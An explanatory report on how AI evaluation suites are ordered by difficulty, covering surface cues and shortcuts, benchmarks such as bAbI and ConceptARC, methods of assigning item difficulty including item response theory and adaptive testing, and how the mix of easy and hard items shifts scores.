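# Ordering AI evaluation tasks from simple to complex, and the problem of surface cues

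## What a graded evaluation is and what it assumes

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks, usually with known right answers, that researchers give to a model to measure what it can do. Many evaluations deliberately include tasks of different difficulty. Researchers report the results for each difficulty level, from easy to hard, and look for the point at which the model starts to fail. They hope to learn something from this point about what the model lacks, which they can't learn from a single overall score.

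Suppose an evaluation suite has three groups of arithmetic word problems. The easiest problems take one step ("Ana has 14 pears and gives away 6. How many are left?"). The middle group takes three steps ("Ana fills 4 boxes with 12 pears each, throws out 5 bruised ones and gives away 9. How many are left?"). The hardest problems take eight steps and use discounts and shared costs to calculate one final number. Suppose a model gets 98% of the one-step problems right, 91% of the three-step problems and 30% of the eight-step problems. Most readers would conclude that the model can do one-step and three-step arithmetic, and that its limit lies somewhere between three and eight steps.

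Those scores are invented, but real suites look much like this. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts hacking tasks by the experience a human would need, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly concludes that models began completing "expert-level" tasks in 2025, up from "apprentice-level" tasks in 2023.

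Sometimes the limit looks very sharp. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave seven models chains of one to twelve small sums, in which each result feeds into the next. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 100% on chains of one to four steps and 0% on all longer chains. Errors that compound from step to step, which the paper gives as the reason for failures on long chains, can't fully explain this drop. If each step succeeded independently with probability $p$, accuracy on $n$ steps would be $p^n$, and a model that is perfect at four steps should be nearly perfect at five. So something else changed at the fifth step, in the model, the problems or the marking, and the accuracy figures alone don't show which.

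### The vocabulary

An *item* is one question or task that the evaluator scores on its own, such as the question about Ana's 14 pears. A *graded suite* is a set of items arranged by difficulty, and a *level* is a group of items in it with similar assigned difficulty, such as all the three-step problems. The *target skill* is the ability that the author of an item wants to test. For the pear problems it is something like working out from a description which quantities to combine, and then combining them correctly. (That is arguably two abilities already.)

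A *surface cue* is a feature of an item that predicts the right answer without requiring the target skill. In simple word problems, the word "left" tends to go with subtraction, so a solver could look for "left" and subtract the smaller number from the larger. This is a *shortcut*, a way of answering that relies on surface cues or on flaws in the scoring. It gives the correct answer, 8, for Ana's pears. It would also earn full marks on the whole one-step level, provided that no item used "left" in a problem that needs addition, such as "Ana gave away 6 pears and has 14 left. How many did she have at first?" A solver could also exploit a flaw in the scoring, for example by listing every number from 1 to 100 when the marking program accepts any response that contains the right number.

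Children do this too, and researchers in mathematics education have studied it for decades. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) describes "direct translation", in which a student turns the numbers and keywords into an equation without picturing the situation. The best-known demonstration is a nonsense problem: a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? In the original study, 78% of first- and second-graders answered by adding the numbers or applying some other operation to them. The same habit often works on ordinary textbook problems.

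### Two senses of "ordering"

A suite can be "ordered from simple to complex" in two quite different ways.

Researchers usually give the model each item separately and sort the results by difficulty afterwards. For example, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, sent each puzzle to the model in an independent call with no earlier context. The model therefore cannot practise on easy items first, and shuffling the items would not change its scores, apart from chance variation.

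The alternative is to present the items in sequence, so that the solver meets the easy ones first and builds on them. AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a chain of attack steps, come close to this. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. A model that gets stuck at step 11 produces no evidence about its ability at step 20. The solver can also learn from earlier items. Human test-takers often get this benefit when models don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people may receive instructions and practice trials while the models they are compared with receive neither.

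In this report, a graded suite is a set of items sorted by difficulty. The model need not be given the items in that order, but if it is, that affects how the scores should be interpreted.

### What the inference needs

To get from "the model passes the three-step level and fails the eight-step level" to "its limit lies between three steps and eight", one has to assume three things:

1. The order is right for the model under test, so that what the suite's author calls harder really is harder for that model.
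2. Passing a level shows that the model has the target skill.
3. Harder levels need the skills of the easier ones.

People rarely state these, perhaps because with human pupils and school arithmetic they seem too obvious to mention.

The order can fail even when tasks are ranked by a simple count of steps. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) reports the accuracy of 14 models on medical calculations of one, two and three steps. For most models, accuracy falls as steps are added, as expected. Qwen3's drops from 95.5% to 84.5% to 68%. But Huatuo-o1, a medical model, scores 51%, 51.5% and 54%. The three-point rise may be noise, but even flat accuracy would be a problem for the suite, because the model fails about half the items at every level and the number of steps doesn't explain why. The cause seems to be something that all three levels share.

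Whether harder levels contain the easier skills depends on how the author built them. An eight-step word problem is made up of single steps, so a solver that can't reason through single steps can't reason through the whole problem. Levels based on human experience may not contain the easier skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 tasks into four levels: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years of experience. The tasks cover cryptography, web exploitation, reverse engineering and other specialities. An expert cryptography task may not require any of the skills in an apprentice web task, so a model could pass the expert task and fail the apprentice one.

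Surface cues threaten the remaining assumption, that a model that passes a task has the skill the task is meant to test. Two well-known test suites were designed to make this assumption hold.

### bAbI: one skill at a time

The reading tests in use in 2015 drew on school science exams and short stories. Almost any question in them required several abilities at once, so a wrong answer gave little indication of what had gone wrong. Dissatisfied with these tests, Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research proposed 20 much simpler tasks, known as bAbI, in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). They took the idea from software testing. Each task would ideally be a "leaf" test, which checks one aspect of behaviour in the simplest possible way and depends as little as possible on the others. Further tests could then combine them.

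A small simulation of people walking between rooms and carrying objects generated most of the text. In task 1, a single sentence contains the answer. If Mary travelled to the office, she is in the office. Task 2 requires combining two sentences. If John is in the playground and John picked up the football, the football is in the playground. Task 3 requires three, for questions such as where the apple was before the kitchen. Other tasks cover skills such as counting, negation and simple deduction. Each bAbI task is a group of questions that target one skill, with 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The pass mark was 95%, which Weston and colleagues call arbitrary.

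One of their results shows the graded inference working about as well as it can. A memory network, a type of model that looks up earlier sentences before it answers, scored 100% with one or two supporting sentences and 20% with three. The original design made exactly two lookups. When the researchers let the network make a variable number, its score on three supporting sentences rose to 100%. Story length could also have explained the original scores, since *What's my model inside of?* (2024) gives averages of 6, about 16 and about 52 sentences for the three tasks. But the researchers changed the lookups and left the stories as they were, so the improvement showed that the two-lookup limit had caused the low score.

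Weston and colleagues describe task 6, plain yes/no questions, as a prerequisite for task 9, which adds negation. The original memory network scored 47% on task 6 and 65% on task 9. Both scores are well below the 95% pass mark, so the results are consistent with the prerequisite order if each task is simply passed or failed. But if the percentages are read as degrees of skill, the prerequisite would seem harder than the task that builds on it.

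The group argued that a system that failed a bAbI task would probably fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning, but that a system that passed all 20 was not necessarily close to full reasoning. This caution was wise, since later researchers found that models could answer some bAbI questions with part of the input withheld.

### ConceptARC: easier on purpose

ConceptARC was a response to two problems with an earlier benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. ARC consists of 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a 2020 competition, the best program solved 21% of the hidden puzzles and the runner-up 19%. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, worried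 that ARC "might be too challenging". Many of the puzzles are hard for people too, and a test that nearly every program fails can hide real progress. They also objected that solving one counting puzzle doesn't establish that a program can count, because it may have solved that puzzle some other way.

In response, they built a suite around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "same and different" and "extend to boundary". Each concept has 10 tasks, which vary in complexity and abstraction, and each task has three test grids, for a total of 480 items. Most are easy for people. With three attempts per grid, human accuracy was above 80% on every concept. The suite has no numbered levels and forms a single step in the grading, as a simpler companion to ARC.

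Lowering the difficulty made the test more informative. The two competition programs scored almost the same on ARC, but on this easier test they differed by an average of about 23 percentage points per concept. The tasks within each concept were varied to guard against shortcuts. Moskvichev and colleagues admit that a few tasks can still be solved by a shortcut, such as copying the test grid, but they think it highly unlikely that a program could solve most of a concept group that way.

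Machine scores have risen since 2023, when GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of the 16 concepts. Beger and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 scored 77% on grids encoded as text, compared with 73% for people, with one attempt each. They also asked for the rule behind each answer. In a closely related setting, where o3 could run Python code, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people.

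### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance and competence. *Performance* is what a test-taker does, such as the score it gets, and *competence* is the underlying ability that the test is supposed to measure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with one student who lacks the knowledge but passes by cheating, and another who has the knowledge but fails because of anxiety. It also notes that researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost exclusively to successes. They suspect that a model with a good score lacks the ability much more readily than they suspect that a model with a bad score has it.

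There is some dispute about whether the distinction between competence and performance suits AI models at all. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests one measurable version, in which the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words are its competence and its answers to prompts are its performance. The older, looser meaning is enough for a graded suite, though, because the question is whether the score would hold up if the test conditions changed but the skill being tested did not.

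Scores on a graded evaluation often don't reflect the ability being tested, and they can understate it. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Liu and Ran, 2026) tests models on word problems with two to six operations on numbers of three to six digits, with 100 problems for each combination. The models answered the same problems in two formats, either working through them in words or writing a short program in the language Lean, which a computer then ran. With six-digit numbers and internal reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 73% at two operations to 21% at six when it answered in words, but only from 100% to 92% when it wrote programs.

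| Operations (six-digit numbers) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in words | 73% | 58% | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Answers as Lean programs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 92% |

To write a correct program, the model has to work out which quantities to combine and in what order, and it could evidently do that for six operations most of the time. Its main difficulty was carrying out the long calculations in words. With three-digit numbers, it still got 87% of the six-operation problems right without a program. So the limit of around four operations suggested by the top row is real if the target skill includes calculating by hand, but largely an artefact of the answer format if the target skill is understanding the problem.

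## How tasks are assigned a difficulty

Liu and Ran could use the number of operations in their arithmetic problems as the difficulty level, but few tasks have such a count. Nobody can count the operations in a chess puzzle, and even when a task has something to count, that may not be what makes it hard for a model.

Researchers have five main ways to assign a difficulty to a task. They can ask the task's author, look at how well people did on it, count some property of it, estimate its difficulty from the answers of many models, or rate each ability it requires. These methods often put the same items in a different order, and when they do, the level at which a model "starts to fail" depends partly on which method the evaluator chose.

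### Authors' labels

An item's writer can state how hard it is, usually by choosing one of a few categories. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists several examples. MATH, a collection of competition problems, has five levels. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, each question's difficulty is the average of two experts' ratings on a four-point scale. For OlympicArena, a broad reasoning benchmark, language models sorted the questions into three levels.

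Difficulty labels take little effort to assign, and an author can label an item that nobody has tried to solve yet. But they are coarse. Two items labeled "hard" may differ widely in difficulty, and the gap between easy and medium need not match the gap between medium and hard.

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) assigned difficulty more carefully than most in *ENGTRACE*, an engineering benchmark built from 150 templates. Each template is a short program that generates many versions of a problem with different numbers. Experts scored every template on its concepts (one principle or several combined), its mathematics (from simple algebra to differential equations) and the length of its chain of dependent steps. They used these scores to label 58 templates Easy, 58 Intermediate and 34 Advanced.

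Even problems with the same label can take different numbers of steps. One Easy template asks for the peak flow of rainwater from a piece of land. In some versions all the land has the same use, and the solver only has to put three numbers into a formula. In others the land has two uses, and the solver first has to calculate an average runoff coefficient weighted by area. Such variation is common, as 92 of the 150 templates produce problems with two or more solution paths.

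Authors also judge difficulty by human standards. An expert may call a problem advanced because students only meet it in their final year, but its place in the curriculum may have little to do with whether a language model gets it wrong.

### Human pass rates and solving times

Pass rates base a task's difficulty on how many people solved it rather than on its author's opinion. Ding and colleagues collected such data from three sources. The organisers of American school mathematics competitions publish the percentage of students who solved each problem. Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Lichess, a chess site, record which users solved which problems, along with a rating for each user.

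For the programming and chess problems, Ding and colleagues used Glicko-2, a refinement of the Elo rating system used in chess. Each attempt counts as a game between the person and the problem. A problem gains more points if a strong player fails it than if a beginner fails it. The calculation also uses the date of each attempt, because players improve. Every problem receives a difficulty score with a margin of uncertainty.

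A pass rate depends on who took the test, so it needs some correction for the strength of the solvers. If 40% of entrants solve one problem in a contest for 13-year-olds, and 40% solve another in a contest for the best students in the country, the two problems aren't equally hard.

A human difficulty score also belongs to the version of the task that people saw, which can differ somewhat from the version given to models. Lichess players see a board, but Ding and colleagues converted each position into a written list of moves from the start of the game. They also collected evaluations from Stockfish, a very strong chess program, as extra information for the models. The list of moves may make a puzzle harder, and the evaluations may make it easier. Ding and colleagues also dropped competition problems that make no sense without their multiple-choice options, which suggests that the models had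 to answer the remaining problems without the options that many of the students had.

The other common human measure is solving time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses it to calculate a "time horizon" for each model. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in its suite, runs the model on the tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. If a model has a two-hour horizon, it succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. (The model itself may need only minutes. The two hours measure the task.)

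This scale is appealing because its units mean something outside the test. Most readers know roughly what two hours of skilled work involves, but very few could say how hard a puzzle rated 1,900 is.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer, and METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. With five tasks, one more success raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points. Adding more tasks this long is expensive because timing each one takes a skilled person at least two working days.

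Measuring difficulty by time also confuses it with the amount of work. Correcting the formatting of 900 references and finding a subtle fault in a large program might each take someone two days. A model could be good at one and very bad at the other, and a single time horizon would not show this.

These human measures are useful for testing models only if people and models tend to find the same things hard. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) offers at most a hint that they do, since it tested only one person on a small set of questions. Pall tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and gave 60 of the harder ones to an adult with no background in finance or law. The person answered all 11 questions about interpreting rules correctly, but only 9 of the 16 numerical ones. Over the full set, the models also did better on interpretation (84%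 on average) than on numerical reasoning (67%). Pall concludes that the order of difficulty was the same for the models and the person. This is true of those two categories, but the models did best at spotting contradictions between two passages, which was only the person's third best category of four.

### Structural difficulty

*Structural difficulty* is difficulty set by a countable property of the task, such as the number of operations in a word problem. The property can also be a distance, as in MedConceptsQA, a test of medical codes, where a question counts as harder if its four answer options are closer together in the hierarchy of codes.

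The evaluator needs no test-takers or expert opinion to assign difficulty this way, and can generate as many new items as necessary at any level. If the property is the number of steps, the harder levels contain the same kinds of steps as the easier ones, which satisfies one of the three assumptions behind graded results.

Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, applied the idea to medicine. They started from a knowledge graph, a large network of facts in which every link connects two things. One link might be that diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease, and another that kidney disease causes anaemia. Together they form a path of two links from diabetes to anaemia. Dedhia and colleagues sampled such paths and had a language model turn each into a multiple-choice question about a patient. The resulting test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions in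 15 categories of disease. Each category has 100 questions from paths of two links, 100 from three, 30 from four and 15 from five.

The path length describes how a question was built, but a solver may reach the answer by another route. One of the published examples comes from a path that leads from a rare lung disease, pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, to pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs), and from there to a treatment. The question describes a patient with sand-like deposits in the lungs, which point to the rare disease. But it also gives the pressure in the pulmonary artery, which is far too high, so a solver can diagnose the hypertension without identifying the rare disease. Only one of the four treatments listed, sildenafil, treats hypertension of this kind. However, the solver also has to recognise a condition from its symptoms, and the path length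 doesn't count that as a step.

Links aren't equally hard either. A fact about heart attacks and one about a rare congenital disorder each count as one link, although the first probably appears far more often in a model's training data. Dedhia and colleagues also noticed that paths of more than three links often ran through weak or meaningless relations, which made the questions less coherent and less likely to be correct. They kept only a small set of meaningful long paths for the test and had two language models check the questions. Still, if models do badly on questions with five links, an evaluator should check the quality of those questions before attributing the failures to the models' reasoning.

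### Item response theory

*Item response theory* (IRT), which comes from educational testing, is a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The input is a table with a row for each AI model, a column for each item, and a 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) in each cell. The output is a difficulty for each item and an ability for each AI model, all on the same scale.

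Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, set out the main versions. The simplest is often known as the Rasch model:

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the test-taker, $b$ is the difficulty of the item and $P$ is the probability of a correct answer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is 50%. The table shows what happens when a model with ability 1 meets three items of different difficulty. (The last row includes guessing, which comes next.)

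| Difficulty of the item ($b$) | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta - b$ | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| The same with a guessing floor of 25% | 91% | 63% | 34% |

Since $\theta$ and $b$ can't be observed directly, the standard approach is to find the values that make the actual table of answers most probable. Only the difference $\theta - b$ affects the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged. An ability of 1 in one analysis therefore isn't comparable to an ability of 1 in another unless the two analyses share some models or items.

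In the Rasch model, the chance of success on a very hard item is close to zero. That can't be right for a question with four options, because a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. The usual remedy is a guessing floor $c$:

$$P = c + (1 - c)\,\sigma(\theta - b)$$

With $c = 0.25$, the chance of a correct answer on the hardest item in the table rises from 12% to 34%, as if the model solved the item 12% of the time and guessed correctly in a quarter of the other cases. Ding and colleagues tried versions of IRT with one to four parameters and found that the plain Rasch model and this version with guessing worked best on their data.

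The right floor can be higher than one divided by the number of options. Pall's contradiction questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would score about 50%. But the correct answer is "no" for 53 of the 62 questions, so a program that always answered "no" would score 85%. Two of the twelve models scored less than that.

Zhou and colleagues use a version with two further parameters. One is the *discrimination* $a$, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The other is an upper limit $d$, for items that even very strong models sometimes get wrong, for instance because the question is ambiguous:

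$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

The failure rate, the share of models that fail an item, is a simpler measure of difficulty than $b$. If every model answers every item and the Rasch model is correct, the two measures put the items in exactly the same order. In practice the failure rate is a poorer measure, mostly because it depends on which models took the test. An item with difficulty 1 has a failure rate of 88% among models with ability −1 and 12% among models with ability 3, so someone who compared the failure rates on an old leaderboard and a new one might think the item itself had changed.

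Failure rates also don't account for guessing. Suppose models with ability 1 fail both a four-option question and an open question 66% of the time. With the guessing floor included, the four-option question has a difficulty of 3, while the open question, where guessing is useless, has a difficulty of about 1.7. Finally, the same change in failure rate corresponds to a larger change in difficulty near 0% or 100%. Among models of equal ability, a rise in the failure rate from 50% to 60% corresponds to 0.4 units of difficulty, while a rise from 89% to 99% corresponds to 2.5.

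However, IRT needs many answers, and it is easy to draw conclusions that a small table of answers can't support. Zhou and colleagues analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks using answers from 12 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. The difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. They conclude that even the hardest questions are far below the best models' level.

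This may overstate the gap. The analysis estimates four parameters for each item from at most 12 answers. If all 12 models fail an item, it could be very hard (a high $b$) or one that almost no model will ever solve (a low $d$). Some hard items may therefore have ended up with a moderate $b$ and a low $d$. Zhou and colleagues tested the stability of their estimates by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the items, and the new difficulties correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.95. But the subsets used the same 12 models, so this doesn't test whether 12 different models would produce similar difficulties.

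An analyst also cannot use models' answers to rank items by difficulty if every model passes them, as all twelve models did on 143 of the 406 items in Pall's benchmark. IRT alone also cannot assign a difficulty to a new item until some models have answered it.

The versions of IRT described here also give each model only one ability parameter, $\theta$. A model that is excellent at algebra and poor at negation gets a value somewhere in between, which doesn't show what the model can't do. And $b$ measures how hard the item was to get right by any means, so a surface cue that helps weak models will lower it.

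### Adaptive testing

Once each item has a difficulty, an evaluator can choose items to suit the model. The most useful items are those whose outcome is hard to predict. An evaluator learns little from asking a strong model a hundred easy questions, because the results are predictable.

*Fisher information* measures this usefulness. For an item with discrimination $a$ and no guessing, it is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is largest when difficulty equals ability. For the model with ability 1 and items with $a = 1$, an item of difficulty 1 provides 0.25 units of information, and an item of difficulty −1 or 3 provides 0.105. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so 100 items of difficulty 1 give a standard error of 0.2. Matching that with items of difficulty 3 would take about 238 of them. With a guessing floor of 25%, each of those harder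 items would provide only 0.028 units, because a correct answer could easily be luck.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system called ATLAS on this principle. They estimated each item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor from the answers of more than 3,000 models. A new model starts with an item of medium difficulty. After each answer, ATLAS updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next item at random from the five unused items that would be most informative for a model of that ability. It stops when the standard error of the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, ATLAS needed 41 items instead of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157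 on average, on a scale where the models range from about −3 to 3.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to follow a model during training. In a simulated training run, the most informative HellaSwag items were very easy at the beginning and very difficult at the end, so no fixed selection would have suited the whole run. On MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, the method gave steadier results than random samples with fifty times as many items. It also better predicted how models would rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Measuring ability with IRT improved the predictions, and choosing items adaptively reduced the noise.

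These are large savings for anyone who wants to rank models, but adaptive testing is less suitable for finding out where a model fails. Each model answers different items, mostly ones it could plausibly get right or wrong, so the percentage of correct answers means little by itself. A model that does well at the start also gets few easy items afterwards, so the test will seldom reveal failures on easy items.

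Li and colleagues first removed items that more than 95% of models solved, and items that strong models solved hardly more often than weak ones. There is good reason to distrust the second group, because Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. But some items in that group could be good questions about something that strong models are no better at than weak ones, and a person looking for gaps in ability would want to keep those.

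### Rating the demands of an item

An evaluator can rate how much an item demands of each of several abilities instead of giving it a single difficulty score. The eight-step word problems with discounts and shared costs might get a 1 for specialist knowledge, a 2 for reading comprehension and a 4 for keeping track of intermediate results. A question about the side effects of a rare drug might get a 5, a 2 and a 1 on the same three abilities.

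Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced a system of this kind, ADeLe, in 2025. According to *Lost in Benchmarks?*, ADeLe uses rubrics to rate the cognitive demands of items and builds a profile of each AI system's capabilities from those ratings. It produces a list of demands for each item and a list of strengths and weaknesses for each system.

This method comes closer than the others to explaining why a model fails. If a model passes items that demand a lot of knowledge but fails those that demand a lot of tracking, the evaluator knows which items it failed and has a possible reason why. The ratings also don't depend on which models were tested, and an evaluator can rate a new item before anyone has answered it.

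The ratings are only as accurate as the rater's idea of how to solve the item, though. A rater who has the intended solution in mind will record the demands of that solution, even if a shortcut demands almost nothing. Hard items also tend to demand more of everything, and if knowledge and tracking demands always rise together, evaluators cannot determine statistically which of them caused the failures. The suite needs items that are high on one demand and low on the others, and its developers may have to write them specially.

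EngTrace uses a small version of this method. Its experts rated each template's concepts, mathematics and length separately, but the level they assigned combines all three.

### When the methods disagree

The question writer assigned Pall's difficulty labels using a structural rule. The 160 easy items take a single step, the 182 medium ones require several clauses or a calculation, and the 64 hard ones involve several regulatory documents or complex arithmetic. If the labels matched what is hard for models, accuracy would fall from easy to medium and again from medium to hard, but it did so for only 3 of the 12 models.

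That is hardly better than chance. Three levels can come in six orders, so about 2 models in 12 would show a steady fall even if the labels were meaningless. The small number of hard items may partly explain the result, because a score of 80% on 64 items has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which could hide a slight decline. Pall treats the result as evidence about the labels rather than the models, which seems right. The type of question was a much better guide to difficulty, because the models largely agreed on which of the four types were hard.

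Labels like these could easily lead an evaluator to a wrong diagnosis. A model with equal scores on all three levels would seem to handle extra reasoning steps, when the levels may not differ in difficulty. A model that did worse on the items labeled easy would seem to have a strange gap in its basic skills.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model whose scores fit the difficulty labels best, is doubtful evidence for them. Its score fell the most, from 83% on easy items to 69% on hard ones, when a program compared its answers with the reference answers. But its overall score rose from 76% under this strict marking to 95% when another language model judged the same answers. The strict marking therefore accounts for many of its apparent errors, and possibly for some of the decline.

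In EngTrace, all eleven models did worse on problems labeled Advanced than on those labeled Easy, by 0.6 to 18 percentage points. But after a correction for the number of comparisons, the difference was statistically significant for only one model, or for four with a different test.

The length of the solution separated the models more clearly. The templates calculate every intermediate quantity, so Gull and colleagues could count how many of these "milestones" each problem has. On problems with six or more, the five weakest models scored zero on 10% to 25% of their answers, and the five strongest on at most 6%. For all the models together, each extra milestone raised the odds of a wrong answer by about 21%. A model that gets 2% of the problems with two milestones wrong would then get about 9% wrong with ten. (The trend was clear in only 3 of the 11 models individually, so this isn't a precise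 ruler either.)

The labels are still somewhat useful. Experts read 137 wrong answers from four of the models and found that most of the errors were calculation slips, which are more likely in a long solution. Conceptual errors were rarer on Easy problems than on Intermediate and Advanced ones. A model may fail an Advanced problem because the solution is long or because the ideas are difficult, and the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

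In a further experiment, Gull and colleagues gave three models the necessary equations. The model with the most conceptual errors, gpt-oss-20b, improved by about 7 percentage points, partly because it returned fewer empty answers. The other two hardly changed, as one would expect if they could already produce the equations and their errors had other causes.

ICD-Bench has a built-in structural measure of difficulty, the number of links in a question's path, but Dedhia and colleagues sorted the questions by how often a model answered them correctly. They had QwQ-32B, an open model, answer every question 16 times, and divided the questions into five groups by the share of correct answers. QwQ-32B's reasoning did get much worse on questions with four or five links. But more than 80% of the questions have two or three links, so path length is little help in telling which of those are hard.

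Sorting questions by a single model's failures can exaggerate another model's lead over it. Dedhia and colleagues trained QwQ-32B further on 24,000 medical questions, and they report that the new model's lead over the original grows as the questions get harder. The original scores close to zero on the hardest group, but this is to be expected because the group consists of the questions it had failed. Any model with different weak spots would show a growing lead over QwQ-32B on questions sorted this way, even if it were no better overall. However, other models that had no part in the sorting also did worse from group to group. This suggests that the order reflects more than QwQ-32B's particular weaknesses, though it doesn't explain what makes the hardest questions hard. Path length at least suggests a cause that an evaluator can test, namely the number of facts the model has to combine.

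## How the mix of easy and hard items changes a score

However an evaluator assigns difficulty, most benchmarks end up reporting a single number, the share of items the model got right. That number depends on the model, but also on how many easy and hard items the benchmark contains. With two levels, it is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{easy}} \times \text{accuracy on easy items} + w_{\text{hard}} \times \text{accuracy on hard items}$$

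The weights in the overall score are the shares of easy and hard items. Often nobody chose these shares deliberately, and they reflect which questions the authors could find or write.

Suppose model A solves 95% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones, while model B solves 90% and 60%.

| Mix of items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 88.5% | 87% |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 62.5% | 75% |

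A leads by 1.5 points on the first mix and trails by 12.5 on the second, although neither model has changed. The lead changes hands when about 86% of the items are easy. Someone who saw only the first result would choose A and never learn that B solves twice as many hard items. (If A were better on both levels, it would lead under every mix.)

On real leaderboards, changing the mix of items mostly reorders models whose scores were already close. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on the items that least favoured any one model family. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of the comparisons between families reversed. But among pairs within one percentage point of each other, reversals on four benchmarks were 14 to 24 percentage points more common than with random selections of items. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise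 how urgently a patient needs care, found that giving its four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's score but left the ranking broadly similar. Neither experiment directly varied the mix of easy and hard items, but that mix affects scores through the same arithmetic.

### A benchmark as a distribution

Real items have more than two levels of difficulty. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place each item at a point $z$ on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. They represent a benchmark with $n$ items as a distribution $\nu_B$ over that scale, with a weight of $1/n$ at each item's difficulty. A model's score is its accuracy at each difficulty, averaged over this distribution.

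The lead of one model over another is an average of the same kind. Call the lead on the benchmark $D_B$. The evaluator may really want to know the lead under some other mix of difficulties, for example the mix that users will bring. Call this target distribution $\mu$ and the lead under it $D_\mu$. Sun and colleagues prove that

$$|D_B - D_\mu| \le L \cdot W_1(\nu_B, \mu)$$

$W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much the benchmark's mix of difficulties differs from the target's. If the benchmark's weight were sand spread along the difficulty scale, $W_1$ would be the least work needed to reshape it into the target, where work is the share of sand moved times the distance it moves. $L$ is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes with difficulty. A mismatched benchmark therefore distorts a comparison very little if the lead is about the same at every difficulty,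 but can distort it a lot if the lead changes sharply with difficulty.

In the example, the easy items are at 0 and the hard ones at 1. B's lead goes from −5 to +30 points between them, so if it changes steadily, $L$ is 0.35. Changing the first mix into the second moves 40% of the weight across the whole scale, so $W_1$ is 0.4. The bound is 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, or 14 points, which is exactly how much B's overall lead changes, from −1.5 to +12.5 points.

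A lead larger than the bound therefore can't change sign. Running every item more often doesn't make the bound smaller, because repetition reduces random error but doesn't change the mix. Nobody knows $L$ in advance, however, and if a model's accuracy collapses suddenly, as GPT-4o Mini's did at the fifth step in Patil and colleagues' sums, $L$ can be so large that the bound rules out almost nothing.

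### Choosing the target

When an evaluator has no particular use in mind, Sun and colleagues suggest a uniform target, which gives every part of the difficulty scale the same weight. Suppose one model leads another by some average amount over the whole scale, but nobody knows at which difficulties it leads. Any other target gives less weight to some range of difficulties, and the lead may lie in that range. Only a uniform target preserves the full average lead wherever it lies.

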